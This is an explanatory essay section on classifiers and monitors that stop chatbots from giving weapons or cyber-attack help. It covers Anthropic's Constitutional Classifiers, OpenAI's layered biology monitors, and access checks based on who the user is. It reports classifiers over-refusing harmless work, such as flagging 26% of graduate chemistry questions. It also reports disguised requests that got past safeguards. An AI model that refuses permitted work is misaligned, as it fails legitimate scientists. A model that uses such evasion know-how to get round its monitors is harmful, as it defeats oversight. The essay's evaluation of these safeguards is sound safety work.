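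Experts can still disagree about hazardous technical help because their values differ. Two biologists can agree on what a reply would enable but disagree on whether a chatbot should give it, because one puts more weight on medical research and the other on the risk of an attack. These disputes arise in the dual-use cases that are hardest to classify.

The need for specialists also makes labels scarce. Crowd-workers could label the Wikipedia comments in bulk, but few developers could hire enough weapons experts to label hazardous answers at that scale, and a large collection of real hazardous answers would be dangerous to keep. Developers therefore train these classifiers largely on synthetic examples. This makes a known failure of toxicity classifiers more relevant, since they can do well on the kind of text they were trained on and badly on what people really write.

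### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built its classifiers. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules on what the classifiers should block and allow. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals but permits explanations of household products and high-school chemistry.

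Suppose the rules forbid help with forging a passport and permit help with applying for one. A language model not trained to refuse writes many requests of both kinds, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then create more examples by having these translated, paraphrased and disguised, and add ordinary harmless conversations written by contractors. Finally, they fine-tune two language models on the collection.

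One of these models, the input classifier, checks the user's whole message. The other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues looked at what users would have seen before the cut-off. In a test with 10,000 replies to disguised requests, 117 had already revealed harmful information.

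The trained classifiers don't receive the constitution as input, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy with every text. Changing the rules therefore requires new synthetic data and more training, but the main saving is that people don't have to label anything.

Training with the list of permitted topics made the classifiers over 40% better at catching attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Some permitted topics, such as purifying natural gas, getting access to a college laboratory and making a sandwich, share words with forbidden ones but have nothing to do with weapons. Examples like these should teach the classifiers that a word such as "purify" doesn't by itself make a request dangerous.

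Sharma and colleagues also found that starting from a model with no safety training worked best. They suggest that a safety-trained model has already learned a definition of harm, for instance that any discussion of explosives is forbidden, which conflicts with a narrower policy. Several guard models that take a policy as input had the same problem.

In an automated test, Claude refused over 95% of disguised requests for chemical weapons information with the classifiers and 14% without them. The disguises were absent from the training data, so the test measures some ability to generalise. But the requests were all versions of ten questions, and the team chose the classifiers' thresholds using its own collection of such requests, so recall on other dangerous questions could be lower.

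### False alarms among chemists

Sharma and colleagues measured false alarms on several kinds of text, including questions from MMLU and GPQA. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.

| Text | What the classifiers added or flagged |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations | 0.38% more refusals |
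| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more refusals |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% flagged |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% flagged |

The classifiers flagged about one in four of the graduate-level questions, all of which were harmless. They also added nine times as many refusals to chemistry conversations as to ordinary ones. Claude itself had already refused 3.6% of the chemistry conversations. Some of the added refusals may have been correct, since the prompt used to select these conversations chose them only for being about chemistry, not for being harmless.

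Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate of false alarms on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. They compared classifiers of several sizes, setting each threshold so that every classifier caught the same share of attacks, and found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer exam questions. They conclude that these false alarms should become less common as models improve.

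The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears, because the comparison fixed the share of attacks caught at 20%, while the full system catches 95%. A larger classifier might have less of an advantage at the higher rate.

There is another possible explanation for the 26%. The permitted topics are mostly everyday, industrial or school chemistry, so graduate-level questions may have been unlike the harmless examples in the training data. If so, a developer could reduce the false alarms by adding advanced chemistry to the permitted topics, without making the classifier larger. Sharma and colleagues report that adding topics an earlier version had wrongly blocked helped in preliminary experiments. Both explanations could be true, but the record of toxicity classifiers supports the second, since unfamiliar harmless text was a common source of error for them too.

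The rate of false alarms also depends on how much the policy forbids and how cautious the developer is. An early prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. The improved method cut this to about 1.74% with the same broad policy, still several times the 0.38% for chemical weapons alone.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, whose main change is a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request. The old output classifier lacked information it needed because it saw only the reply. Without the request, a list of quantities can look like a cake recipe.

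Rereading every exchange with a large classifier takes a lot of compute. The final system therefore starts with a linear probe on the chatbot's activations, which adds very little compute because the chatbot produces those activations anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate fine-tuned classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage.

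| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final figure, 0.05%, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, during which the system recorded verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% of 2025, which overstates the improvement. Their own rebuild of the older design, with thresholds set under a stricter limit on false alarms, refused only 0.073%. The final design's refusal rate was about a third lower than that, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Computing cost fell by more than the refusal rate. Testers have found ways past every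 version, though the final one had the fewest serious gaps per attempt.

A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high one for scientists. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused 5% of chemistry requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, so the concern about chemists still applies.

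Toxicity classifiers could react to a single swear word. To keep the probe from flagging a whole exchange over one alarming word, the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. Errors overlapped less between the probe and a fine-tuned classifier than between two fine-tuned classifiers, so combining different kinds of classifier caught more attacks than combining two of the same kind.

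### Rare requests and costly misses

Hate made up only 0.7% of random tweets, and requests for help with weapons of mass destruction must be much rarer. Anthropic's newest system refused 0.05% of traffic, including false alarms, so unless it misses most hazardous requests, they are at least ten times rarer than hateful tweets. This rarity makes the failures of toxicity classifiers more relevant, because in both tasks rarity lowers precision and makes missed cases hard to find.

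The harm from a missed case varies much more for hazardous technical help than for toxic language. A missed insult hurts the people who read it, and a hundred missed insults do roughly a hundred times the harm. Most missed requests for hazardous help probably lead to nothing, because the user was only curious or lacked the materials and skill, but a very small number could contribute to many deaths. A metric such as F1, which weights every miss equally, is therefore a reasonable summary for toxicity but a poor one for hazards.

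Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect missed answers with real harm. They imagine a dangerous project with a number of steps, all of which have to succeed. With a fully detailed answer, the user completes a step 95% of the time, and with half the detail, 50% of the time. An unguarded chatbot always gives full answers. With the classifiers in place, they assume that the user gets a full answer for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, so the chance of completing a step is

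0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the chance of success at each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing a ten-step project falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). For a 50-step project, it falls by about five orders of magnitude.

The model allows only one attempt at each step, but as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, a real user can recover from a bad answer by asking again, so the huge reduction for 50 steps is not a forecast. Still, the reasoning shows why an imperfect classifier can be more useful against a long project than its recall suggests. It is much less useful when the user needs just one good answer, because the chance of success then falls only from 95% to 77%.

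### OpenAI's monitors for biology and computer security

OpenAI uses several layers for the same reason. In ChatGPT agent, the model was trained to refuse or answer only in general terms. A fast classifier then picked out text related to biology, and a slower reasoning model decided which level of the biological list it belonged to. The system checked users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies. The system's published test results follow.

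| Layer | Test | Recall or share of safe replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Prompts from expert testers | 87.9% | – |
| Trained model | Difficult prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | – |
| Topic classifier | Text resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor's seemingly low recall was measured on a test that included cases an earlier version had missed and cases near the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so recall on ordinary hazardous requests should be higher. But someone determined to misuse the system would tend to produce difficult cases, so the lower figure is more useful for judging security.

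If the layers failed independently, few unsafe replies would get past all of them. Using the expert testers' prompts for the model, the chance would be

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. This is probably too optimistic. OpenAI built the model's safety training and the monitor around the same list of biological content, so a request that the list doesn't anticipate could slip through both. The figures also come from different tests, and the labels for the topic classifier were synthetic.

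More than a third of the monitor's flags on difficult cases were wrong. OpenAI chose high recall over precision and warned that the system would sometimes block safe uses. A moderator of rude comments might make the opposite choice, so thresholds that worked for toxicity shouldn't be used to set thresholds for hazardous technical help.

OpenAI has since built similar protection for computer security. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose one with safeguards for high cyber capability, so ordinary programmers began to encounter them. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, so they can't be compared with the recall of the biology monitor.

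Computer security is an especially clear case of dual use. A company protecting its servers has to find the same flaws as an attacker trying to break in, and a working demonstration of a flaw is often the best evidence that it needs fixing.

### Harm spread over several requests

An insult usually does its harm in a single comment, but a dangerous project can involve many questions, each of which a student might ask for a good reason. OpenAI estimates that causing severe biological harm with a model's help would take weeks or months of persistent questioning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* points out that this gives a developer time to notice and intervene.

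A classifier that evaluates each message separately may flag none of them, but a developer who reviews the whole account has many chances to notice a pattern. If each of 50 hazardous requests had a 5% chance of drawing attention, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Asking many questions also raises the chance that a legitimate user will be flagged by mistake. If each harmless question from a biologist had a 0.5% chance of being flagged, a biologist who asked 50 would have about a 22% chance of being flagged at least once. A flag on an account is therefore better treated as grounds for review than as proof of misuse. OpenAI combines automated scans of conversations with human review by biological threat experts before it bans a user, and may inform the police in extreme cases.

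For Astra, OpenAI has also given its monitors more context about users it considers high-risk. A related safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tests it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built a monitor of this kind for software agents that plan changes to human genes. It stopped the sequences of requests that they had designed it to detect, but this is little evidence that it would stop others. It refused none of the 288 legitimate plans they tested. They report that, if the plans were independent, the true rate of wrongful refusals would be at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But all 288 came from three templates, and they also report that the upper limit is 63% if each template counts as only one test. A long list of similar test cases can therefore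 establish little about false alarms.

The record of toxicity classifiers is less relevant to harm spread across many messages that look innocent individually, because nearly all the tests scored one text at a time. Harassment can also take this form, but the datasets behind those tests weren't designed to capture it.

### Access that depends on the user

The correct answer to a dual-use request can depend on who the user is and why they are asking. The speaker's identity sometimes matters for toxicity too, as with reclaimed slurs, but a reader can usually recognise an insult without knowing who wrote it.

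Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same request for help testing a computer system for a particular flaw. Of these, 999 are responsible for the system they want to test, and one plans to break into somebody else's. A classifier that sees only the text must give all 1,000 requests the same score, so at any threshold it will either block the 999 legitimate requests or allow the attacker's.

Now suppose the developer checks who the users are. It approves 900 of the legitimate ones, and the burglar has a 5% chance of getting through. If the chatbot helps only approved users, it refuses 99 legitimate people instead of all 999, and the burglar will probably get no help. A larger text classifier could not have achieved this improvement, because it comes from information that was not in the text.

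This also limits how far Sharma and colleagues' argument about larger classifiers applies. A classifier that understands more chemistry should be better at recognising that a chemistry exam question is harmless whoever asks it, but that knowledge won't help it determine whether an anonymous user who wants a dual-use procedure works in a vaccine laboratory.

Developers now offer the same model with different safeguards to different people. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it was preparing a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biological defence and the life sciences. Those customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, where the user's purpose matters, but the system would still block help with weapons.

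How much cyber help GPT-6 Astra gives depends on the user. OpenAI opened the model's most advanced security functions first to a small group of testers, and a programme for people doing defensive work, called Daybreak Blue, is to follow. Other users get the standard safeguards, except those flagged as high-risk, who face the stricter refusals mentioned earlier.

Checking users also produces errors. A university laboratory can prove what it does more easily than a student, an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country with few recognised institutions. An approved user may turn out to be malicious or lose control of the account. Checking users therefore replaces some mistakes about texts with mistakes about people, and it requires the developer to collect personal information. If the developer judges which users are high-risk partly by earlier flags, a chemist whom the classifier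 has often flagged by mistake could face still more refusals.

The record of toxicity classifiers offers little guidance on these errors because those classifiers scored comments without knowing who wrote them. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download cannot vary access by user, which is one reason to consider removing hazardous knowledge from the training data instead.
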